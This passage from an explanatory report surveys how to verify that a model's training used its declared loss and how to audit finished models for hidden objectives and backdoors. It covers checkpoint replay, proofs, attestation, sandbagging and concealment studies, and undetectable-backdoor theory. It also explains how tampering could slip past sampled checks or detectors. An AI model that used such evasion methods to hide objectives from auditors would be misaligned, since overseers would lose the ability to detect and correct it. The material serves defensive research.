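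Few developers have access to anything like this. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that common training services such as Google Colab and Amazon SageMaker have no built-in way to record where a model came from. They also cite a 2024 survey by Stalnaker and colleagues in which only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software.

Even with a complete record, a matching hash proves only that the code is the approved code, not that it is harmless. While the transformers library was averaging its loss incorrectly, a user who compared the package's checksum with the official one would have found a match, because the official code contained the error. If a covert term got past the reviewers, the project would sign and publish it, and every later check of the signature would succeed. The project therefore has to test the code against the declared formula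 before anyone signs it.

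## Checking that a training run used the declared loss

Testing and signing the loss code doesn't guarantee that a particular training run used it. An engineer could start the run from an edited copy, or another package could replace the loss function in memory after the checks finish. A verifier, such as a colleague, an outside auditor or a government, therefore needs evidence from the run itself.

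### Why retraining doesn't settle the question

Training the model again with trusted code and comparing the weights is a reliable check only if all runs that use the declared loss end at the same weights. The one-weight model meets this condition because it ends at 15 wherever it starts. The model that predicts the sum of its two weights doesn't, because training changes both weights by the same amount. For example, a run that starts at 0 and 0 ends at 7.5 and 7.5, while a run that starts at 10 and −5 ends at 15 and 0, though both models predict 15.

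Using the same starting weights and data order helps, but it isn't enough to reproduce a long run exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split large sums into many parts and don't always combine them in the same order. Over thousands of steps, these differences can grow until two honest runs have clearly different weights.

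Comparing the two models' accuracy avoids that problem but misses most of the attacks described earlier, which left accuracy on the main task almost unchanged.

### Replaying short segments

A few training steps are much easier to reproduce than a whole run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer save checkpoints at regular intervals and record the settings and the examples in each batch. A verifier then loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one and compares the result with what the trainer saved. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a match as

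d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are neighbouring checkpoints, xᵢ is the data used between them, g is the declared training procedure, d measures distance and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose the one-weight model's log contains a checkpoint at θ = 12 and another two steps later. If the run secretly included the penalty (λ/2)θ² with λ = 1, the weight went from 12 to 11.4 and then to 10.98, which is the value in the second checkpoint. A verifier who replays the two steps from 12 with the declared loss gets 13.08, and the mismatch exposes the penalty.

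Replaying a training segment works as a check only if the verifier's copy of the loss code is trustworthy. If the verifier uses the same compromised library, the replay includes the covert term too, and the weights match.

Reinforcement learning needs another check because the reward is already computed when the update uses it. If the verifier reuses the logged rewards, the weights will match even if someone tampered with the reward program. The verifier therefore also has to run the approved reward program on the recorded answers and compare its scores with the logged rewards.

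Jia and colleagues wanted to let a model's owner prove who had trained it, and to let a company check work it had sent to other people's computers. They were guarding against someone who claims credit for training without doing the computation, whereas someone who alters a loss usually does the full run. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found weaknesses that let a cheat forge an acceptable log with less computation than honest training requires.

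A trainer must also commit to the log before learning which segments the verifier will check. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer combines the hashes of each epoch's checkpoints into one short value and posts it to a tamper-evident record. The verifier then picks segments using random numbers generated after the trainer posts the value. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that the verifier didn't pick.

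Each segment must also start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the released model. Otherwise a trainer could log an honest run and release a different model. Nguyen and colleagues' protocol doesn't yet check this, although they point out that comparing hashes would be enough.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose someone fabricated or altered a share s of the segments, and replaying any of these exposes it. The chance that k random draws include at least one is about

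1 − (1 − s)^k

If s is 10%, each draw has a 90% chance of missing. The chance that 20 draws all miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the verifier catches the trainer 88% of the time. With 44 draws, this rises to 99%. Rarer tampering is much harder to catch:

| Share of segments altered | 10 draws | 20 draws | 44 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

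The length of the run barely affects these figures, so replay takes a smaller share of the training compute as runs get longer. If each segment has 50 steps, 44 segments come to 2,200 steps, or 2.2% of a 100,000-step run.

An altered loss used throughout training would affect most segments. Even the version of the film-review attack that changed only 10% of batches would alter at least one batch in 99.5% of 50-step segments. But a trainer who tampers with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor, will probably go undetected. In Nguyen and colleagues' test runs, ten draws would have included that segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

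The trainer must not be able to work out when the checking has stopped. If the verifier always draws ten segments and announces them epoch by epoch, a trainer who has seen all ten can do anything for the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding at random, independently for each segment, whether to check it, so that the trainer can't predict later checks from earlier ones.

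### Small changes in every segment

The sampling formula assumes that an altered segment always fails its replay. But a weak covert term could change every segment by less than the tolerance. Sampling more segments wouldn't catch it, because the run would pass even if the verifier replayed all of it.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch as

e = ‖replayed end − logged end‖ / ‖replayed end − start‖

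so an error of 0.04 means that the logged weights are off by 4% of the distance that the replay moved. In the one-weight model, a secret penalty with λ = 0.02 moves θ from 12 to 12.576 instead of 12.6, an error of 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, this step passes, although the run will eventually settle at about 14.85 instead of 15.

Replaying a later step would expose this penalty. Once the altered run has settled at 14.85, its logged weight stops moving, but a replay with the declared loss still moves towards 15, so the error is 1. The weights of a large network never settle this completely, because each batch pulls them in a slightly different direction, but it still makes sense for a verifier to include segments from late in the run.

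The tolerance can't be zero, because even honest replays differ slightly. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces a huge set of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues replayed segments of the verifier's own honest run and generally set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they found. For one type of image network, this tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a logged checkpoint could be wrong by most of the distance the segment was supposed to cover and still pass.

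Rounding errors tend to point in different directions, while mismatches caused by a covert loss term may keep pointing the same way. A verifier might therefore learn more from all the mismatches together than from any one of them. If the rounding errors are independent, averaging over 100 segments reduces them to about a tenth of their size, while a constant mismatch stays the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest modelling hardware variation statistically so that verifiers can distinguish it from cheating. Their alternative is to eliminate the variation, which would allow a much stricter tolerance but could be expensive.

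### What SciCheck has tested

Replay is one of two layers in SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues designed for scientists checking each other's work. In the other layer, which needs no checkpoints, the verifier trains a model by the declared procedure and records statistics about the gradient at every step. A program then looks for unusual patterns in the trainer's statistics.

The most useful statistic was the "effective signal":

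η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

Here ḡ is the average of all the numbers in the gradient, and σ is their standard deviation. If someone reverses the signs of a random share s of those numbers, η falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run. Reversing 10% of them leaves 64% of that value, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. A weakness of this layer is that the trainer supplies the statistics and could copy them from an honest run.

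The experiments used three kinds of small network, each with roughly 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one reconstructed handwritten digits. In the main experiment, the researchers trained 1,620 models for the verifier to judge. Some runs were honest, and the rest had reversed gradient signs, corrupted training labels or images, or a partly fabricated record.

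SciCheck's F1 scores were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 for the three networks. F1 combines the share of dishonest runs that a test rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. SciCheck rejected all the runs with reversed signs or corrupted data. It also rejected 4.4% of the honest runs on the cat and dog photos. The only dishonest runs it missed were fabricated ones, and it passed between 31% and 47% of runs in which trainers had fabricated 10% of the record. The formula gives 35% for ten draws.

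Replay without the statistical layer scored the same as the full procedure on two networks and slightly better on the third, 0.922 instead of 0.906. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the statistical layer requires the verifier to do a full training run of its own. For these attacks, a verifier with access to checkpoints would have lost little by leaving that layer out.

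None of the tests added a covert term to the loss. The tests with corrupted data come closest, because corrupted data also changes the gradient throughout training, but the researchers corrupted at least 10% of the examples. A covert loss with a weight of 5% would correspond to half that rate. Replay with the declared loss should expose a strong covert term, but these experiments don't show how weak a term has to be to go undetected.

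### Fingerprints instead of checkpoints

Storing checkpoints is easy for networks this small but not for large language models. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and the popular Adam optimiser keeps two more numbers per weight, which take another 64 gigabytes in a 32-bit format. A thousand such checkpoints would need 80 terabytes.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of this storage by recording a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update. The software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result. In the model with two weights, the fingerprint could be based on their sum. Changing one weight alone would change the sum, so a cheat would have to change both to keep it at 15. Similarly, in a large network, a change that doesn't affect the fingerprint has to involve many weights, so a replay is more likely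 to expose it.

For each update, the software does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state, along with a hash of the data batch.
2. It lets the training program carry out the update, then records the new fingerprints.
3. It uses a random number to decide whether to replay the update. In the main tests, the chance was 1%.
4. If it replays the update, it compares the results with the recorded ones.
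5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed.

The replays happen on the trainer's own hardware. The verifier only checks the chain of records, which needs only one core of an ordinary processor. If a trainer added 250 undeclared documents, each in a separate update, replaying 1% of updates would catch at least one of the altered updates about 92% of the time. An attacker who changed only one update would have a 99% chance of avoiding a replay.

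Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The tests included added, removed and substituted training data, random changes to the weights, and attempts to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint. None of the tests altered the loss.

For the fast version, Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract, modify or imitate the program that signs the records. This is a strong assumption because the program runs on a computer that the trainer controls, and obfuscation is the main protection for its code and keys. They also describe a version with stronger, cryptographic protection, but chose obfuscation to make the system fast enough.

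### Same function, unknown contents

The record also identifies the function that performs each update. This function takes the current weights, the optimiser's state and a batch of data, and returns the new weights and state. In Liu and Sharma's example code, the function includes the loss. The software hashes the function at the start and uses the same function for every replay.

But the verifier sees only the hash, not the function. Liu and Sharma say that a company doesn't need to disclose the function as long as the training run is consistent with it, which lets the company keep its methods secret. As a result, the verifier can't tell from the certificate alone whether the loss contains a covert term.

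Replays should expose an attacker who switches to an altered loss halfway through a run, because the later updates no longer match the hashed function. But if the covert term was in the function from the beginning, every honest replay includes it, and the run gets a valid certificate. Liu and Sharma limit the function's length so that it can't contain much hidden data, but code that inserts a trigger and changes a label can be very short.

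If the trainer publishes the training procedure, reviewers can test the published loss against the declared formula, then check that the published code produces the recorded hash. Inside a company, the people who approve the objective could do this before the run and give the approved hash to the verifier. A matching certificate would then be evidence that the run used the declared loss, if the signing program was secure.

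### Proving every calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. For the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1, one step has to satisfy

new θ = old θ − 0.1 × (2 × old θ − 30)

Moving from 12 to 12.6 satisfies this equation, but moving to 11.4 doesn't. The trainer could prove that two hidden numbers satisfy it without revealing either. For a neural network, doing the same requires a huge set of equations describing the forward pass, the loss, the backward pass and the optimiser.

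Such a proof can cover every update instead of a sample. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) would reject a run if the trainer had used data outside the approved set, skipped or reordered updates, or changed the learning rate or other settings. A covert loss term would also violate the equations if they contained only the declared loss. But someone has to check that the equations describe the declared loss, because a valid proof shows only that the trainer satisfied the equations as written.

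Rounding is still a problem. Proof systems work with whole numbers in a limited range, so the trainer has to convert the decimals normally used in training into whole numbers. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore allows for small approximation errors.

The main obstacle is the time and memory needed to produce the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system for proving fine-tuning steps in which only a small set of add-on weights changes. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, a run of 1,000 steps would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. For a model with 7 billion weights, the proof of one step used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fitted on an 80-gigabyte processor only because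 the software handled one layer at a time.

Pretraining changes all the weights and takes far more steps. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every step for a large language model. They cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image network small by current standards.

Liang and colleagues instead use a proof that takes less computation. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

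Such a proof shows how well a model scores on a chosen objective, but not which objective it was trained on. A model with a backdoor can have almost the same loss on ordinary text as a clean one, and the proofs for both would be valid. The method could reveal the backdoor only if the auditor's texts happened to include the trigger.

### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash. A verifier compares this signed hash, called an attestation, with the hash of the approved program to check that the right program started.

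In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language models using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. For a training run, it hashes the dataset, the settings, the network design, the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) and the finished model. The processor signs these hashes together with measurements of the software. The system doesn't hash the loss separately, so a verifier has to rely on the measurement of the software that contains it.

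A measurement taken at launch won't include any package that software loads later. The approved software therefore has to contain everything that can affect the loss, or hash whatever it loads after launch.

*PAL\*M* added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, compared with the same protected hardware without its measurements. The slowdown was greater when the software read a large dataset from disk and hashed each record before using it. One job that calculated statistics for a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

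The protected hardware also has a cost of its own, and published figures vary widely:

| Study | Training setup | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|
| *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) | Four graphics processors, average across tests | 8.68 times as long |
| Same study | GPT-2-XL on four graphics processors, after tuning | 3.03 times as long |
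| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight newer graphics processors | About 10% to 13% overhead |

Both studies attribute the overhead to communication, because the processors constantly exchange gradients or other results during training and the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between them. The studies also used different models and software, so the newer processors may not account for the whole improvement. Asad and Grunseid, whose paper comes from the company Confidential.ai, tested a single server and didn't measure communication between servers. The largest language models need thousands of processors in many servers, where the overhead could be different.

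Older graphics processors have no protected mode, and training a large model entirely on a protected main processor is usually too slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to split differentially private training between the two. The main processor keeps the model, the optimiser and the random noise in its protected area and sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary graphics processor. It then repeats a random sample of those calculations to check them. This could reveal that a run clipped gradients to a length of 10 when the declared limit was 1.

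The hardware may not be secure. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust Intel and NVIDIA's designs. They exclude both physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, hardware makers have tended to favour low overhead even when this meant giving up resistance to physical attacks.

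This matters less to a company that rents a cloud provider's computers and worries about one of its own engineers, who probably can't get near the chips. It matters a great deal to a government checking a company that trains models in its own data centre, because that company has physical access to the chips. Replay on a computer that the government trusts would be stronger evidence in that case.

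### Limiting what the training code can do

A suspicious government would also have to worry about the code that the trainer submits for replay. In an extreme example from Baker and colleagues, who study how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, the "training" code could read finished weights hidden in the dataset and copy them into the model. A replay would copy the same weights and match perfectly, although no training had taken place.

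They propose making the trainer divide the code into separate functions that fit the usual structure of gradient descent:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ)) and Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here f is the network's forward pass, Xᵢ is a batch of data, L is the loss, gᵢ is the gradient, and W stands for the weights. The update rule u can use only the current and earlier gradients, and the verifier could limit its code to, for example, 10,000 characters. The verifier connects the functions and isolates them from each other, so the update rule can't read the dataset and the loss function can't overwrite the weights.

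The verifier can also replace the trainer's backward pass with a trusted one, which would expose code that returns the correct loss but an altered gradient. Since the other functions can vary so little, reviewers can concentrate on the forward pass and the loss, which involve far less code than a whole training system.

The covert term, however, can sit in those functions. A loss made of 95% cross-entropy and 5% covert loss is still a loss function that can be trained by gradient descent. An attack that used MGDA would be easier to notice, because loss functions don't normally run their own backward passes. But fixed weights worked nearly as well on the digit reader and would fit the permitted structure. The restrictions therefore make review easier, but review is still needed.

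They could also be inconvenient. Baker and colleagues expect some developers would have to submit two versions of their code, one in the required form and one that runs at full speed, and show that both give similar results. The proposal is at an early stage, and Baker and colleagues list methods for detecting code and data designed to fool replay among the problems that still need research.

### When the declared objective is bad

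A perfect check would show only that the run used the declared objective. If a company's reviewers openly approved a loss that makes its assistant favour the company, replays of the run would match and its attestations would be valid. The rewards behind OpenAI's sycophantic update and its models' habit of mentioning goblins would also have passed such a check.

Replaying a run can also miss mistakes in trusted code. For example, a replay with the official transformers library would have repeated the library's averaging error and found no mismatch. Testing the code against the declared formula could have exposed that error, but not a flaw in the formula itself.

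Baker and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in international agreements, where countries could verify that everyone follows a technical rule without knowing whether it reduces the danger it was meant to address. They leave that question to separate research. For a training objective, answering that question means studying what the formula rewards and how the resulting model behaves, including on inputs that the people who approved the objective never considered.

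## Testing a finished model for a hidden objective

Many organisations use models whose training they can't examine. Some download a file of weights, and others can only send questions to a model on another company's servers. An auditor in either position has no loss code to test and no run to replay, but can still ask three questions about the finished model:

1. Does it behave badly?
2. Does it have a hidden objective, meaning an aim that shapes its behaviour but that its ordinary answers don't reveal?
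3. Did an altered loss cause the behaviour or the objective?

A shopping assistant that recommends a dangerous heater may have learned from bad information. If it also steers customers towards the same manufacturer's kettles, fans and lamps, and gives other reasons when they ask why, a hidden objective becomes a better explanation. Even then, the cause might be a reward that the company approved. A model with a hidden objective can also behave well in every test if no test creates the conditions in which the objective affects its behaviour.

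Auditors have to infer a model's own objective from its behaviour. That objective can differ from the training objective even without tampering, as with the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right.

### Why weights rarely reveal the cause

Suppose an auditor receives the one-weight model with θ = 10. A developer could have trained it on outcomes of 10 and 20 with the secret penalty, or with the same penalty openly approved. An attacker could have left the loss alone and planted a third outcome of 0 in the data, or typed 10 into the finished file. The file is identical in all four cases, so no test of the file can show which one occurred.

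Large networks have the same problem, because an altered loss that creates poisoned examples can be equivalent to the ordinary loss on a poisoned dataset. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists other ways a backdoor can get into a model, including through the random numbers used in training and direct edits to the weights.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes "natural" trojans, which models develop without an attacker by learning false shortcuts. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger.

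Occasionally the weights contain strong evidence of tampering. If an auditor decoded the signs (positive or negative) of the weights and found patients' records, ordinary training couldn't plausibly explain it. But the auditor would have to know how to decode them, and an attacker could have written the records into the weights after training instead of using the loss. An auditor usually needs the loss code, the logs or the checkpoints to establish the cause.

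### Behavioural tests

The most direct audit is to give the model many inputs and examine its answers. This works only if the bad behaviour appears on inputs like the ones the auditor tries. If 3,000 random prompts produce no bad answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% for prompts of that kind.

That would probably expose a broad political bias, which is fairly easy to find, but not a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as signs of American software and a particular company's name. If each trigger appears independently in one test prompt in 1,000, both appear in one in a million. Standard privacy audits similarly missed the leak through companion images because they didn't include the right inputs.

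An auditor can improve on random prompts by following up on anything odd. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent does this. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, and trained each model not to reveal its behaviour under questioning.

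The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
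| The model continues an answer the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| An adjustment to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another AI model generated a variety of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, these three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The honesty adjustment did harm because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

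Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When such a model wrote the user's message, it wrote as someone who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

The agent's success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against disclosing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosure. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An altered loss would usually teach a behaviour by rewarding it rather than describing it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide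 to that case.

Even that figure may be optimistic, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops more diffusely, but a more capable agent might do better. The results don't include a false-alarm rate, since every model had a planted behaviour.

Auditors with access to the weights can also train a model to be more forthcoming. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2025) fine-tuned models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. When questioned, the models then also admitted to hidden objectives, and the F1 score for detecting these rose from 0 to 0.98. But Li had given the models their objectives as written instructions, which they could repeat. A model that acquired an objective through its loss function has no such text and might be unable to describe the objective.

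### Audits by human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment with human auditors, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The study also introduced the technique of having a model write the user's next message.

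Auditors can therefore find a concealed objective in at least some cases. The experiment didn't include benign models designed to test for false alarms, so it can't show how often auditors would wrongly suspect one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added such models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the team could add distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the five.

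A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the two altered models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing an altered model and flagging all three innocent ones. The distracting habits made innocent models look suspicious in transcripts and triggered a deception test based on the models' internal activity.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the altered models' full performance and exposed the altered model the auditors had missed. But it sometimes also raised benign models' scores, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

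These results come from one team of auditors and only a few models, so they can't give reliable detection rates. But they suggest that measuring success only on altered models makes auditing look easier than it is.

### Searching for a trigger

Unlike ordinary training, a trigger search keeps the weights fixed and changes a pattern t that the software adds to every input:

minimise over t: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(M(xᵢ + t), z) + c × size(t)

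Here M is the suspect model, z is an answer the attacker might want, and c controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. The auditor repeats the search for each possible answer. If changing nine pixels can make M label every photo "hen", while every other answer needs hundreds, "hen" is suspicious.

This test assumes a small trigger and a fixed covert answer. It would suit the object recogniser that output "hen", but would probably miss the digit reader that added digits, because its covert answer depended on the image.

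Reese and colleagues describe trigger search as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models got larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but worked best on small models for which auditors had a reference set. Methods built for one kind of model, such as image recognisers, often failed on another.

Text triggers are difficult to search for because there are so many possible phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete.

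Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that avoids most of this search. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, which often include the trigger, and tests phrases taken from them. A trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next token. The trigger also makes the output unusually predictable and often works even when incomplete.

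According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Most models are probably clean, so even a fairly low false-alarm rate could make most of the scanner's flags wrong, as with membership inference.

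Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. A summariser that flatters a politician in different words each time would pose a similar problem. The scanner also works only if the model has memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

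*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that analyzes a model's weights without running the model. Its statistic ranked part of the trigger above every other token in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The language models were small, one with 360 million weights, and TrojAI's experience suggests that this kind of analysis gets harder as models grow.

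### Inspecting internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Auditors often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to recognise a kind of behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes for models that misbehave after a trigger. These probes scored a case of imminent misbehaviour higher than an ordinary case more than 99% of the time, and some worked without any examples of the trigger. But the probes can detect the behaviour only when a prompt sets it off, and they rely on it producing activations similar to those in their training examples.

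Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can often interpret. On AuditBench, these features gave the agent little benefit overall, but on one model, features related to regulation and criticism of government helped it discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the same technique on models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers already knew the triggers, so the results are better evidence of how such a backdoor works than of how to find one.

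Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires less prior knowledge. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no examples of the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and examines the ones on which their activations differ most.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort when users expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. Another suspect model slanted its answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The difference was 7 standard deviations on prompts that met both conditions, compared with 3.7 on prompts that came close to meeting them.

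This method produces a ranking that someone still has to examine. It also needs test prompts fairly close to the trigger, and the researchers specified a few such groups by hand among their 518. If a suspect model slanted all its answers, the second model would probably learn the slant too, and the difference between them would disappear. An attacker who controls the loss can also train a model to evade a known detector, so results on ordinary backdoors may overstate a detector's reliability.

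### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a backdoor could defeat every practical detector, including those not yet invented. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

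Their backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model h̃ and produces a secret key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| is negligible

where h is a model from honest training. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under black-box undetectability, T can only send the model inputs and read its answers. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because T also gets the model's full design and weights.

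The black-box construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each application, such as the last digits of some entries, as a signature on the rest, and overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. A 40-digit signature, for example, would be practically impossible to guess.

The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who reads the weights can't create an input that sets off the backdoor, because the model contains the public key for checking signatures but not the private key for making them. They might still notice the signature checker, which the construction isn't designed to hide.

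The white-box construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, but it covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer of random features:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

The software draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the correct data and training procedure but tampers with the random draw of gᵢ. In essence, the attacker picks a secret key k and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, while cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Because every term in the sum changes sign, the model's answer does too.

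An efficient test that distinguished these draws from honest ones would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems have no efficient solution. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. This construction relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in noisy data.

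This attack changes neither the loss nor the data, so a bank with proof that the company ran the declared procedure on the declared data could still receive a backdoored model, unless the bank also supplied or checked the random numbers.

### What the theorem leaves open

An efficient detector that correctly classified every model as clean or backdoored could distinguish the altered random features from unaltered ones, which would solve the lattice problem. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no such detector exists. By the same reasoning, the signature construction rules out a universal detector that can only query models.

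The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable or that attackers can easily use undetectable ones. Its white-box proofs cover networks whose first layer stays random, while training normally changes all of a deep network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call these constructions a proof of concept and leave open whether they could survive gradient descent. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible" goes beyond what their white-box proofs establish for ordinary deep networks.

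The definition also requires the backdoored inputs to be extremely rare in ordinary data. A model that gives slanted advice on a common topic answers ordinary inputs differently from an honestly trained model, so the theorem doesn't rule out detecting it.

An altered loss may also be a poor way to install a cryptographic backdoor. Kaneko studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn to recognise the triggers from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can use the same training procedure to learn them too, so an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

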